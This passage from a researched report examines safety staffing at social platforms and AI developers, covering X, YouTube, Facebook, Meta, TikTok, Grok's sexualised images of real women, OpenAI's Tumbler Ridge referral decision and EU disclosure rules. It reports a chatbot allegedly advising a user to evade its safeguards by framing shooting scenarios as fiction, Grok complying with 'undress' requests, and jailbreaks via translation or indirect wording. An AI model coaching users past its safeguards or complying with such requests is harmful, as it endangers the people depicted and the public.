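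Musk had also promised to defeat spam bots, but the researchers found no sign that fake activity fell after the purchase, and some sign that it grew. To find fake accounts working together, they looked for accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order, reposted the same unusual posts, or were active at nearly the same times. Each method picked out roughly 4,000 of 3.1 million accounts, and none of these groups posted significantly more or less after the purchase. The methods make mistakes, and one marked the National Basketball Association's official account as part of a coordinated network. Randomly chosen accounts looked more like bots after the purchase, but a sample weighted towards busy accounts showed no significant difference.

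The study covers only English posts, which make up 31% of posts on X, and its list of slurs won't catch the coded language that extremist groups use to avoid moderators.

### Other changes at X

Hickey and colleagues don't claim that the staff cuts caused the increase in hate speech. The increase began just before Musk took over, when the old staff were still in place. Users may have expected him to relax the rules, since he had said he would.

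Elon Musk also relaxed X's content rules. In April 2023 X removed protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy. It also adopted a policy of leaving some hateful posts up but showing them to fewer people. Under the new rules, even a fully staffed team of excellent moderators would have left up posts that they would have deleted a year earlier.

X also let banned users return. It told the Australian regulator it had reinstated about 6,100 accounts between November 2022 and May 2023, a figure the regulator understood to cover Australia alone. X had suspended 194 of these accounts for hateful conduct. Meanwhile, some users were leaving for rivals such as Mastodon and Bluesky, and the US held midterm elections two weeks after the sale.

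Transphobic posts rose by about 260% and homophobic ones by about 30%. This difference is a rough clue that the rule change and the beer boycott mattered more than the staff cuts, which would probably have increased all three kinds of slur by similar amounts. Staffing could still have played a part, because a smaller team would find it harder to cope with a sudden surge.

X also changed researchers' access to its data during the study, and Hickey and colleagues lost theirs. As a result, their sample of ordinary posts is incomplete for December 2022 and much thinner for 2023. The change made it harder for outsiders to measure the effect of the cuts just as that effect might have started to appear.

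A better test would compare parts of X that lost different numbers of staff under the same new rules. For example, if X had lost all its Japanese-speaking moderators but none of its Spanish-speaking ones, a larger rise in hate speech in Japanese would suggest that the staff cuts contributed. That comparison isn't possible with X's worldwide totals. At best, the case shows that hate speech rose on X after it cut its safety staff, loosened its rules and readmitted banned users.

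### When the moderators went home in 2020

In March 2020, Facebook and YouTube sent reviewers home because of Covid-19. Both had hired heavily in recent years after publicly pledging to do so. The companies kept the same owners and broadly the same rules, and they hadn't chosen to spend less on safety, so the effect of losing reviewers is easier to see than at X.

YouTube's automated systems normally flagged videos for human reviewers, who decided what to do about them and cleared millions every quarter. Without enough reviewers, YouTube let the software remove videos on its own and accepted more mistakes. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the alternative was to remove only what the remaining staff had time to check, which would have left more harmful videos up.

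| YouTube | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos restored after an appeal | About 41,500 | 161,000 |

The removal figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and the appeal figures from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. On these figures, removals rose by 87% from the previous quarter, although YouTube said they had more than doubled. Removals more than tripled for violent extremism and child safety, where the company deliberately accepted lower accuracy. Some of the videos removed in those categories were harmless dares and challenges involving children.

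Successful appeals are better evidence of mistakes here than in Anthropic's case, because the share of removals that people appealed hardly changed, from 2.7% before the switch to 2.9% after. More frequent appeals therefore can't explain why the success rate doubled, and the software was almost certainly making more mistakes. The total number of mistakes is much less certain. At least 161,000 videos, or 1.4% of removals, were wrongly taken down. If the removals that nobody appealed were mistaken just as often as those that people did appeal, the total would be about 5.7 million, but as with Anthropic's bans, that is surely too high.

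YouTube softened the effect of these errors by putting extra resources into appeals and usually not giving strikes, which can cost a user their channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. In September 2020 the company told the Financial Times that it was bringing back more human moderators because the software had removed too much.

Facebook and Instagram removed more of some kinds of content and less of others. Most of the figures below come from *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020), and those on suicide and child exploitation come from Gizmodo's coverage of the same data.

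| Content the company acted on | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million |
| Terrorism, Facebook | 6.3 million | 8.7 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | About 1 million | About 480,000 |
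| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 |

Hate speech removals rose because Facebook had just improved its automatic detection in English and expanded it in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian. The software could act on many of these posts without waiting for a reviewer. Rosen, then the company's head of integrity, explains that Facebook relied heavily on people to judge posts involving suicide and child exploitation, and to improve the systems that find identical or nearly identical copies.

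Because of this second job, losing even a few reviewers can do a lot of damage. Suppose a reviewer confirms that an image breaks the rules and the software then finds 50 copies of it. If nobody reviews the first image, the company removes 51 fewer images.

The type of harm also affects whether a company can let software decide alone. When YouTube wrongly removed a video of a harmless dare, the person who posted it was annoyed and could appeal. A post about self-harm may be a plea for help or part of someone's recovery, and deleting it by mistake could cut that person off from friends who would have responded. Facebook may therefore have been less willing to accept errors with self-harm posts, although Rosen doesn't give this as a reason.

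After reviewers went home, the number of posts about suicide fell by 46%, from 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 911,000. Some accounts compare the 911,000 with the 5 million for the last quarter of 2019, which makes the pandemic look responsible for a fall of more than 80%. Most of that larger fall must have had another cause, because it had happened by the end of March, and reviewers were at home for only the last weeks of that quarter.

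Instagram also stopped letting users appeal removals of alleged terrorist content. According to EFF, a digital rights group, users had appealed about 8,100 of these removals in the first quarter. In the second quarter, Instagram removed more than 380,000 such posts and received no appeals. The number of successful appeals would therefore have been zero that quarter, no matter how many posts Instagram had removed by mistake.

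Instagram's enforcement numbers recovered before its review workforce did. In July to September 2020, its actions on suicide content rose to 1.3 million from 277,400, and its actions on child exploitation rose to 1 million from 481,000. Review capacity was still below normal, according to *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020), but the company had better detection and was sending its remaining reviewers the most sensitive cases. A company that has lost reviewers can therefore make up for some of the loss within months, at least if it has engineers to improve the software, but X lost most of its engineers.

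The 2020 test has its own weaknesses. People under lockdown spent more time online and posted about different things, and detection software was improving anyway. Removal counts also don't measure how much harmful material remained. Facebook normally estimates that from samples of what users view, but it stopped doing so for nudity and graphic violence during the second quarter to concentrate on removals. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records later changes to some of Facebook's 2020 figures, including those on suicide and self-injury. These weaknesses probably don't reverse the main pattern, in which software kept up removals for some harms while appeals and the most sensitive categories depended on people.

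### Meta and TikTok replace moderators with AI

The pandemic forced Facebook to rely more on automation, and its parent company, Meta, has since chosen to do much the same, starting with reviews of new features before launch. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that AI would take over many of these reviews, including some on youth risk, violent content and AI safety. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* adds that Meta was starting to see language models outperform people "for select policy areas". Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, accepted that the reviews could be more efficient but warned that quality would suffer if the company went too far (Fortune, 2025).

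Meta (2026) turned to moderation next, announcing in March 2026 that it would introduce more advanced AI across its apps over several years to find scams and other serious violations. According to RTÉ, the company planned to rely less on outside vendors and argued that software was better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas such as drug sales, where offenders keep changing tactics.

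The change was faster than "several years" suggests. By June, language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review, and Meta wanted to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. These figures come from a Financial Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The newspaper expected the change to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost was the motive and points to the tests in which its models made 13% fewer mistakes than people.

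In November, employees gave the Guardian a much worse account. Some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to the passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). Harrison Dupré instead reports that teams still have half or two-thirds of their staff, which would be a smaller cut. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Others said that users, even those who knew someone at the company, had more trouble getting mistakes corrected than before.

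Meta's 13% drop in errors could be accurate even if moderation got much worse for some users. Suppose human reviewers check 950 posts in English and 50 in Amharic, and get 10% wrong in each language, or 95 and 5 posts. If an AI checks the same posts and gets 77 wrong in English and 10 in Amharic, total errors fall from 100 to 87, or 13%, while errors in Amharic double. Meta could show whether this happened by publishing results for each language and type of violation.

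Someone also has to decide which answers in such a test are correct. For difficult posts, this requires experienced people who know the policy and the language. If a company cuts too many of them, it loses the means to check its software and one way to correct it.

The argument for automation is still strong. Reading abuse all day can do lasting psychological damage, as it did to Sama's labellers in Kenya. The writer Charles Arthur, quoted by Heer, notes that critics object both when people have to do this work and when AI replaces them. If software makes these decisions equally well, sparing thousands of people that experience is a real benefit, though it doesn't help those who lose their jobs.

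In October 2024, TikTok told Reuters that it was laying off fewer than 500 employees in Malaysia, many of whom worked in moderation, as it moved towards using AI for that work. In 2025 it planned to close a trust and safety team of about 150 people in Berlin, where the union ver.di organised strikes, and to cut several hundred trust and safety jobs in London. TikTok says that its automated systems remove more than 80% of the violating content it takes down, and that the changes would make moderation faster and more effective.

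That percentage covers only the violations TikTok found. If software removed 85 bad videos and moderators removed 15, the figure would be 85% whether TikTok had missed 10 others or 10,000. Britain's Communication Workers Union argued that TikTok was replacing people with immature technology and putting users at risk. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, complained that the company had given her committee no credible data showing that the cuts would improve moderation.

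The unions want to protect their members' jobs, so their warnings need checking too. But TikTok has the data and could publish error rates from before and after the change.

### Which lessons apply to AI developers

At a frontier developer, classifiers already do most of the first-line work, so AI has no large workforce of people reading ordinary posts to replace. Larkfield, the invented developer with 80 employees on misuse and 220 vendor staff, could probably lose some of its labellers without much immediate effect. But a 30% cut, the same as X's, would remove 90 people, which could include all 80 employees. Only contractors would then remain, with nobody to write rules or decide whether to call the police. X's figures are a good reason to ask which jobs a company has cut before asking how many, especially when the team is small.

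Meta, one of the companies most committed to automation, still plans to keep people in charge of account appeals and reports to law enforcement, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*. Those jobs are a small part of moderation at Meta but a large part of the human work at an AI developer. Meta's plans therefore suggest that people should still do much of the work of a frontier developer's misuse staff.

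Facebook's experience with copied images applies only partly to AI developers. Hash matching still depends on a person confirming the first image, but text classifiers need fewer human labels than in 2020, because a reasoning model can follow a written policy and AI can write many of the training examples. A team that lost its labellers today would be less affected than Facebook was, though it would still need people to spot new kinds of misuse.

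YouTube could make up for missing reviewers by removing more videos. Half of the appeals it considered in that spring quarter of 2020 succeeded, and it put those videos back. Similarly, a developer whose chemical weapons specialist is away can tell its model to refuse more chemistry questions. Students would get worse answers, but the company could reverse the change in a day. It couldn't undo police visits to the homes of harmless users, so it needs people to check those cases before referring them to law enforcement.

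Losing expertise is probably worse for an AI developer than for a social platform. If Meta cuts a team from 40 people to 20, the remaining 20 can still remember why the rules have certain exceptions. If Anthropic has only one or two people who understand a particular weapon, a single resignation could remove most of what the team knows about it. Written policies and old case files would help a successor if someone had kept them up to date. There is little direct evidence from AI developers, so this comparison is an inference from how specialised their safety jobs are.

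AI developers also face language gaps, although these should be narrower than on social platforms. Tonneau and colleagues found that good moderation on Twitter would take at least ten times as many people for Arabic as for German. In 2023, researchers at Brown University could often get GPT-4 to answer harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu. Models have become much better at such languages since then, and a developer can improve its model's refusals in every language at once. But when a classifier flags a possible threat in Zulu, a reviewer still has to tell a real plan from a joke or a song lyric, and a translation may lose the slang or tone needed to do that.

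X's slower handling of user reports is less relevant to AI developers, because they receive few such reports. A developer may fall behind in reviewing flagged conversations without any user noticing. To detect the delay, it would have to measure from its own records how long those conversations wait for a reviewer.

Harm from staff cuts may also take longer to appear at an AI developer than on a social network. When Facebook lost reviewers, its figures changed within one quarter because it handled millions of posts. A developer's classifiers would keep running after a cut and might work well until attackers found a way around them. The most serious cases are so rare that even a large increase in risk could go unnoticed for years.

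Suppose that one serious attack gets past a developer every four years on average with a full team, and every two years after a cut. If these attacks occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−0.25), or 78%, with the full team and e^(−0.5), or 61%, with the smaller one. The rate has doubled, but a year without an attack is still the most likely result, so a quiet year is very weak evidence that the cut was safe. The company could learn more in a week by hiding realistic test cases among its flagged conversations and measuring how many the remaining staff catch and how quickly.

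## Staff numbers and authority: the Grok and Tumbler Ridge cases

Hidden test cases measure a team's capacity by showing how many dangerous conversations the staff catch and how quickly. They are a poor measure of its authority, since nobody has to delay a launch or lose a customer over a fake case. A team needs both capacity and authority, because if its staff find a share c of the dangerous users and the company acts on a share a of their recommendations, the company stops c × a of those users.

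Suppose 100 Larkfield users are planning violence. The staff find 60 of them and recommend action on each, but the leaders follow only a fifth of the recommendations, so the company stops 12. Doubling the team might raise the number found to 80, and the company would then stop 16. If the leaders instead followed four-fifths of the recommendations, the company would stop 48 with the original team. But if a company always followed its staff's advice and its staff found only 20 of the 100 users, hiring would do much more good than changing who makes decisions.

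The formula wrongly assumes that every recommendation is correct. Leaders are right to refuse, for example, when an investigator wants to report a harmless novelist to the police. Authority matters when the recommendation is sound and the company has a commercial reason to ignore it.

Two cases from 2026 test the distinction between staff numbers and authority. xAI had a tiny safety team and leaders who wanted fewer restrictions. At OpenAI, about a dozen employees discussed a single account, but the company didn't call the police.

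### Grok's sexualised images

In December 2025 xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph. Users asked Grok to edit photos of real women to show them in bikinis or sexual poses, and by January the images had spread widely on X.

The best estimate of the volume, reported by Siddiqui and colleagues, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, and that 23,000 of them appeared to show children. That is about 190 images a minute, including one appearing to show a child every 41 seconds. The estimate covers sexualised images, a broader category than naked or illegal ones, so Musk's statement that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" could be true even if the figure of 23,000 is accurate.

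xAI had months of warning. One person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone from spring 2025 onwards, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June a post on X about such edits got more than 27 million views. X's safety teams also repeatedly warned management, according to two insiders.

Meanwhile, xAI was loosening its limits on sexual material. It had originally told staff on several teams to skip such material when reviewing Grok's outputs, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By summer 2025 that rule had changed, and the person working on the image generator heard that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. Musk was also promoting a new measure of success, "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok.

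After the scandal broke, xAI first restricted image generation to paying accounts, which critics saw as charging for abuse. Later in January, X said it would block images of real people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal". The reporters found that US users could still make such images in the Grok app afterwards. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. xAI also began hiring for its safety team.

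The company had little commercial reason to hurry. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period in December. This growth doesn't show that people wanted the undressing feature, since some of it may have come from the publicity or from interest in a new model.

The new filters only partly worked. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a WIRED investigation, published by June 2026, that examined hundreds of public Grok links. It found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real women, including a member of Congress. Users often got past the filters by describing scenes indirectly. But researchers told WIRED that the filters seemed to have reduced "undressing", and users on deepfake forums were complaining about them.

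Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that xAI had broken privacy law by launching the tool without appropriate safeguards, and that the company had still not shown that its new safeguards worked.

### What a larger team could have done at xAI

If a reviewer needed ten seconds per image, checking the 3 million sexualised images within those 11 days would have taken about 200 people. They would also have had to check all the harmless images, and would often have deleted a picture only after the woman's colleagues had seen it. A rule built into Grok that makes it refuse to undress real people applies to every request at once. Building it takes a few engineers and an executive willing to lose the traffic.

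The timing of the response suggests that willingness was in shorter supply than capacity. X announced its block within weeks of the scandal, when xAI was only starting to recruit, so the new employees are very unlikely to have built it. xAI may have added capacity by moving engineers from other projects, but its leaders could have done the same in the summer.

The X teams that raised the alarm were certainly much larger than xAI's team of two or three, yet their warnings seem to have changed little before the launch. X had 2,849 trust and safety staff, including contractors, in May 2023, though the number may have been quite different by 2025.

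More staff would have helped with other failures. X's filters relied mostly on hash matching to find child abuse material, so they missed newly edited photographs. Engineers could have built a classifier for such images before December. One person at xAI with clear responsibility could have taken calls from X's safety teams, who didn't know whom to contact. Testers could have tried the indirect wording that users later discovered.

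Other companies' tools show that such blocks were feasible. When WIRED tried some of the prompts on them, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused. Google's Gemini rejected one prompt but produced an image for another, although Google has a far larger safety workforce than xAI. A handful of prompts is a weak test, but the Gemini result suggests that a large workforce doesn't guarantee a good filter.

Cost does not justify the team's small size. SpaceX, which bought xAI in early 2026, told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities tied to Grok. That amount would cover nearly nine years of costs for the 100-person team estimated earlier, though it may also be meant for claims unrelated to these images.

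The best argument for a larger safety team is that size can create authority. Leaders can easily ignore three people who ask for a delay, but would find it harder to ignore sixty with test results showing 90% compliance, partly because some of them might resign and explain why. Three senior employees with safety responsibilities announced in early December that they were leaving, but their reasons are not public. xAI's leaders also decided how many people to hire, so the small team may have resulted from their priorities more than it caused the scandal. If a regulator had forced xAI to employ sixty safety staff without giving them any power over launches, Grok might well have behaved the same way.

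### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

Tumbler Ridge is a small town in northern British Columbia, Canada. In June 2025 one of its residents, Jesse Van Rootselaar, described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and OpenAI's automated system flagged the account. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw the posts as a sign of real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the police, but the leaders decided not to.

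OpenAI banned the account. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that the activity had not met the company's criteria for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users missed. The company found the account only after the shooter's name became public, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy.

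On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, injured about 25 other people, and killed herself.

A referral might not have prevented the attack. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A report from OpenAI could have prompted them to check whether the guns were back, or they could have just filed it with earlier reports. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), an article highly critical of the company, accepts that nobody can know what a report would have changed.

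OpenAI also had a serious reason for setting a high threshold. It told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a family.

### What OpenAI promised afterwards

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting in Ottawa in late February. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said that the company had brought no "substantial new safety measures", according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). O'Leary's letter followed on 26 February and made four main promises:

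- OpenAI would keep improving its criteria for law enforcement referrals, with advice from the Canadian government and experts.
- It would set up direct contacts with Canadian police.
- ChatGPT would direct users in distress to local helplines and other support.
- OpenAI would get better at detecting banned users who return, and would periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

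The letter contained no commitment to a specific number of reviewers or investigators. That was reasonable, since nobody had shown that OpenAI had too few people to read the account in June, and twice as many reviewers applying the same criteria could easily have reached the same decision. The letter also didn't specify who makes the final decision when investigators and executives disagree, which is a more important omission.

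O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had changed its criteria "several months ago". A user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before the company would consider a referral. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the June account "if it were discovered today".

If the new criteria came into force before the attack, OpenAI could have reviewed old cases and referred this one. Suppose a company has banned 3,000 accounts for violence under its old rules and needs half an hour to re-read each. The work would take 1,500 hours, or about ten weeks for six reviewers each spending 26 hours a week on it. A busy team would probably never find the time. It isn't public whether OpenAI tried, or exactly when the criteria changed.

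In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). The Next Web points out that Altman's letter contained no specific policy commitments and that OpenAI could reverse its other changes at any time.

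### Who decided not to call the police

OpenAI and the people suing it disagree about how the company reached its decision. In April, seven families of people killed or injured in the attack sued OpenAI and Altman. One complaint alleges that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities and that leadership chose not to (Michigan Public, 2026).

Students, teachers and others who were at the school filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. Their allegations are more specific, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators.

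One of these complaints alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone below him made the decision and that Altman approved it. The phrase means that the plaintiff believes this but doesn't know it first-hand. Lehane is not a defendant.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies this account. He told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon. He also denied that political or public relations considerations play any part in such decisions.

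British Columbia filed its own lawsuit on 21 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff. It cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal for this claim.

| Account | Who decided | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal, February | OpenAI's "leaders" | People familiar with the matter |
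| O'Leary, February | "OpenAI", because the case fell below its threshold | Company statement |
| Families' complaint, April | The company's leadership, against a safety team's advice | Allegation |
| Witnesses' complaints, September | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval | Allegation, partly "on information and belief" |
| Kwon, September | Not Lehane | Company statement |
| British Columbia, September | Altman and other leaders | Allegation citing the Journal's sources |

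The table has six rows but far fewer independent sources. The province relies on people who spoke to the Journal, and the families' lawyers may have drawn on the same reporting. Retellings also differ on who made the decision. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes as if the dozen employees made it themselves, while The Next Web states as fact that leaders overruled staff. The Journal's own account falls between the two, describing a debate in which some employees wanted to call the police. It doesn't give the views of the rest or say whether the investigators made a formal recommendation.

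Kwon's denial is specific about Lehane, but in the quoted statement Kwon doesn't say who made the decision or whether that person rejected the investigators' advice. His statement and the Journal's report are both consistent with an account that the September complaints don't allege, in which an executive outside global affairs applied the written threshold and rejected the investigators' advice.

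That possibility would still leave a question about authority, because even on Kwon's account, the investigators report to the chief strategy officer, whose job presumably includes the company's commercial interests. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that nobody examines the companies' safety systems except those who profit from them. But Marple was speaking about the industry in general, and had left the team by the time of the June decision.

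### The lawsuits up to December 2026

The September complaints brought the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Eby blamed the new cases on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

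OpenAI's other main argument is that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. In a motion that became public in less redacted form on 7 December, it denies having the same duty as a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI had filed the motion weeks earlier, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (IT之家, 2026).

The motion also defends ChatGPT's behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the chatbot refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The company accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported that ChatGPT had advised her to get around its safeguards by calling mass shooting scenarios fictional, and had praised an ammunition device she made with a 3D printer.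 Both accounts could be accurate, because a model can refuse many of a user's requests and still give dangerous help with others.

The number of refusals may also count against OpenAI. The company says that after updates in autumn 2025, Van Rootselaar complained about the new model and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. OpenAI had closed her first account in June, so she was presumably using the second one by then. If many of the refusals happened on that account, the model was repeatedly refusing her requests while no reviewer knew that a banned user had returned. How the refusals were split between the two accounts isn't public, and some may have been about things other than violence.

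On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed. She ordered the release on 8 December of court documents that quote them, with narrow redactions of weapons advice and some names. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that neither the RCMP nor the provincial government had asked for secrecy. The complete logs are still under negotiation.

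The conversations show what the reviewers could read, so they should help outsiders judge whether the June account met the old threshold. Finding out who made the decision would take internal messages or testimony, which may never become public if the judge dismisses the cases or OpenAI settles them.

### Which failures more staff could have prevented

| Failure | Would more staff have helped? | Most likely cause | Evidence |
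|---|---|---|---|
| xAI launched image tools that would undress real people | Not much, without power over the launch | Authority | Several former employees; the company did not comment |
| X's filters missed newly edited images of children | Yes, if they were engineers | Tools | One insider |
| X's safety teams didn't know whom to contact at xAI | Yes, even one person | Numbers and unclear responsibility | Two insiders |
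| Users still got past Grok's filters months later | Probably | Tools, and permissive rules | WIRED's tests |
| OpenAI did not refer the June account | Probably not | Threshold, and perhaps authority | OpenAI confirms the threshold but disputes the claims about who decided |
| OpenAI missed the second account | Possibly | Tools | OpenAI's own letter |
| OpenAI did not refer the old case under its new criteria | Possibly | Numbers or procedure | Inference; the date of the change is unknown |

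Threshold and authority are hard to separate in the June decision, because whoever sets a threshold in advance has authority over every later case. The public record doesn't show who wrote OpenAI's old criteria. If its investigators did, they may simply have misjudged the risk. If executives wrote them to avoid awkward calls to the police, commercial concerns could have determined the outcome long before anyone read Van Rootselaar's messages.

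OpenAI made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, which shows that its staff can now get at least some cases to the police. That figure doesn't include cases in which investigators recommended a referral and someone above them refused. Publishing the number of these refusals would reveal more about the team's authority than publishing the size of the team.

xAI's case is clearer because the leaders' wishes were visible in the product itself. Its terms of service still said in 2026 that Grok might generate "sexual situations", and Musk defended allowing nudity of imaginary adults. A company can permit that and still protect real people, but its safety staff then have to distinguish fictional adults from real ones in a huge number of images. For that job, xAI would need both the extra staff and leaders willing to let them block popular requests.

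## What the law requires companies to disclose or provide

Neither xAI nor OpenAI had a legal duty to publish how many people worked on misuse of its chatbot when Grok produced its sexualised images and OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account. Laws on safety staffing exist, mostly in Europe, and take three forms. Some require a company to publish staff numbers, some require it to provide adequate resources whether or not it publishes anything, and others let a regulator demand figures that the company would rather keep private. The difference matters because Larkfield could satisfy a disclosure law by publishing an accurate count of a team that is far too small.

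### Germany's early staffing reports

Germany passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) in 2017. *Human Resource Management in Social Media Content Moderation* (Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez, 2026) describes it as the basis for several later European initiatives. The law required social networks with at least 2 million registered users in Germany to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish regular reports, which had to describe the staff who handled complaints, including their expertise, languages, training and support.

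The first reports covered January to June 2018.

| Company | People handling NetzDG complaints | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 65 | 886 |
| YouTube | About 100 | 214,827 |
| Twitter | More than 50 | 264,818 |

On these figures, Facebook had one person for every 14 complaints and YouTube had one for every 2,100. These ratios are not a reliable comparison of how much care each company took, because Facebook's total left out complaints made through its ordinary reporting tool. Its NetzDG complaint form was hard to find, and many users complained through the ordinary tool instead. In 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for incomplete reporting. Facebook's figure of 65 staff may well have been correct, but nobody could judge the team's capacity from it without a proper count of the complaints it handled.

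### Who has to count moderators under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) replaced most of NetzDG in 2024. Under Article 15, online services above a certain size must publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. The report must describe their automated tools, the complaints they received, and the training and assistance they give to moderators, but it doesn't have to give the number of moderators.

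Article 42 adds duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act classes these as either very large online platforms, such as YouTube and X, which make their users' content available to the public, or very large online search engines, which let people search, in principle, all websites. Both must report every six months, but Article 42(2) requires only the platforms to disclose how many people they assign to moderation, broken down by official EU language.

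The omission of search engines from Article 42(2) looks deliberate, because the paragraphs before and after it name both platforms and search engines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out a compulsory reporting template in which both must fill in the rows on monthly users, but the rows on moderators are marked "Only for VLOPs" (very large online platforms). Lawmakers may have reasoned that a search engine has fewer posts to moderate because it mostly lists pages that other companies host. That reasoning applies less well to a chatbot that writes its own answers than to Google Search.

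### How the template counts people

The template solves some of the counting problems that make voluntary figures hard to compare. A platform must report the moderators it employs separately from those it hires through outside contractors, give totals in full-time equivalents, and explain how it calculated them. It must also describe the moderators' qualifications, training and psychological support.

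For each language, the platform counts everyone who understands it at level B2 or above on the standard European scale, roughly the level needed to follow a newspaper article or a complicated argument. If ten full-time reviewers at Larkfield all speak French and German at that level, the company reports ten people for French, ten for German and ten in total, so adding up the language figures would count each reviewer twice.

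It is unclear whether an engineer who builds a classifier is a "moderator", so Larkfield might report 20 employees or something closer to 80. Read literally, the definitions also omit moderators employed by another company in the provider's group. An internal moderator must be "directly employed by the provider", and an external one must work for a company outside the group. OpenAI, for example, provides ChatGPT in Europe through an Irish company. If that company had to fill in these rows, a reviewer employed by its American parent would fit neither definition. A sensible company would probably count that person as internal and explain the choice.

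### What Google's figures show

Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers January to June 2025, just before the template became compulsory. It gives moderator numbers for the platforms YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping, but none for Google Search, so the gap in staffing disclosure for search engines exists in practice as well as in the law's wording. Search received 4.7 million complaints from EU users in those six months, nearly ten times as many as YouTube, excluding complaints about advertisements on both services. Without moderator numbers for Search, outsiders can't compare its complaints with its staffing, as they can for YouTube.

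YouTube had more than 8,600 full-time equivalents working on moderation worldwide, including contractors and temporary staff. Some of its language figures were:

| Language | People evaluating YouTube content |
|---|---|
| English | 3,198 |
| Spanish | 525 |
| French | 250 |
| German | 246 |
| Czech | 56 |
| Slovak | 6 |
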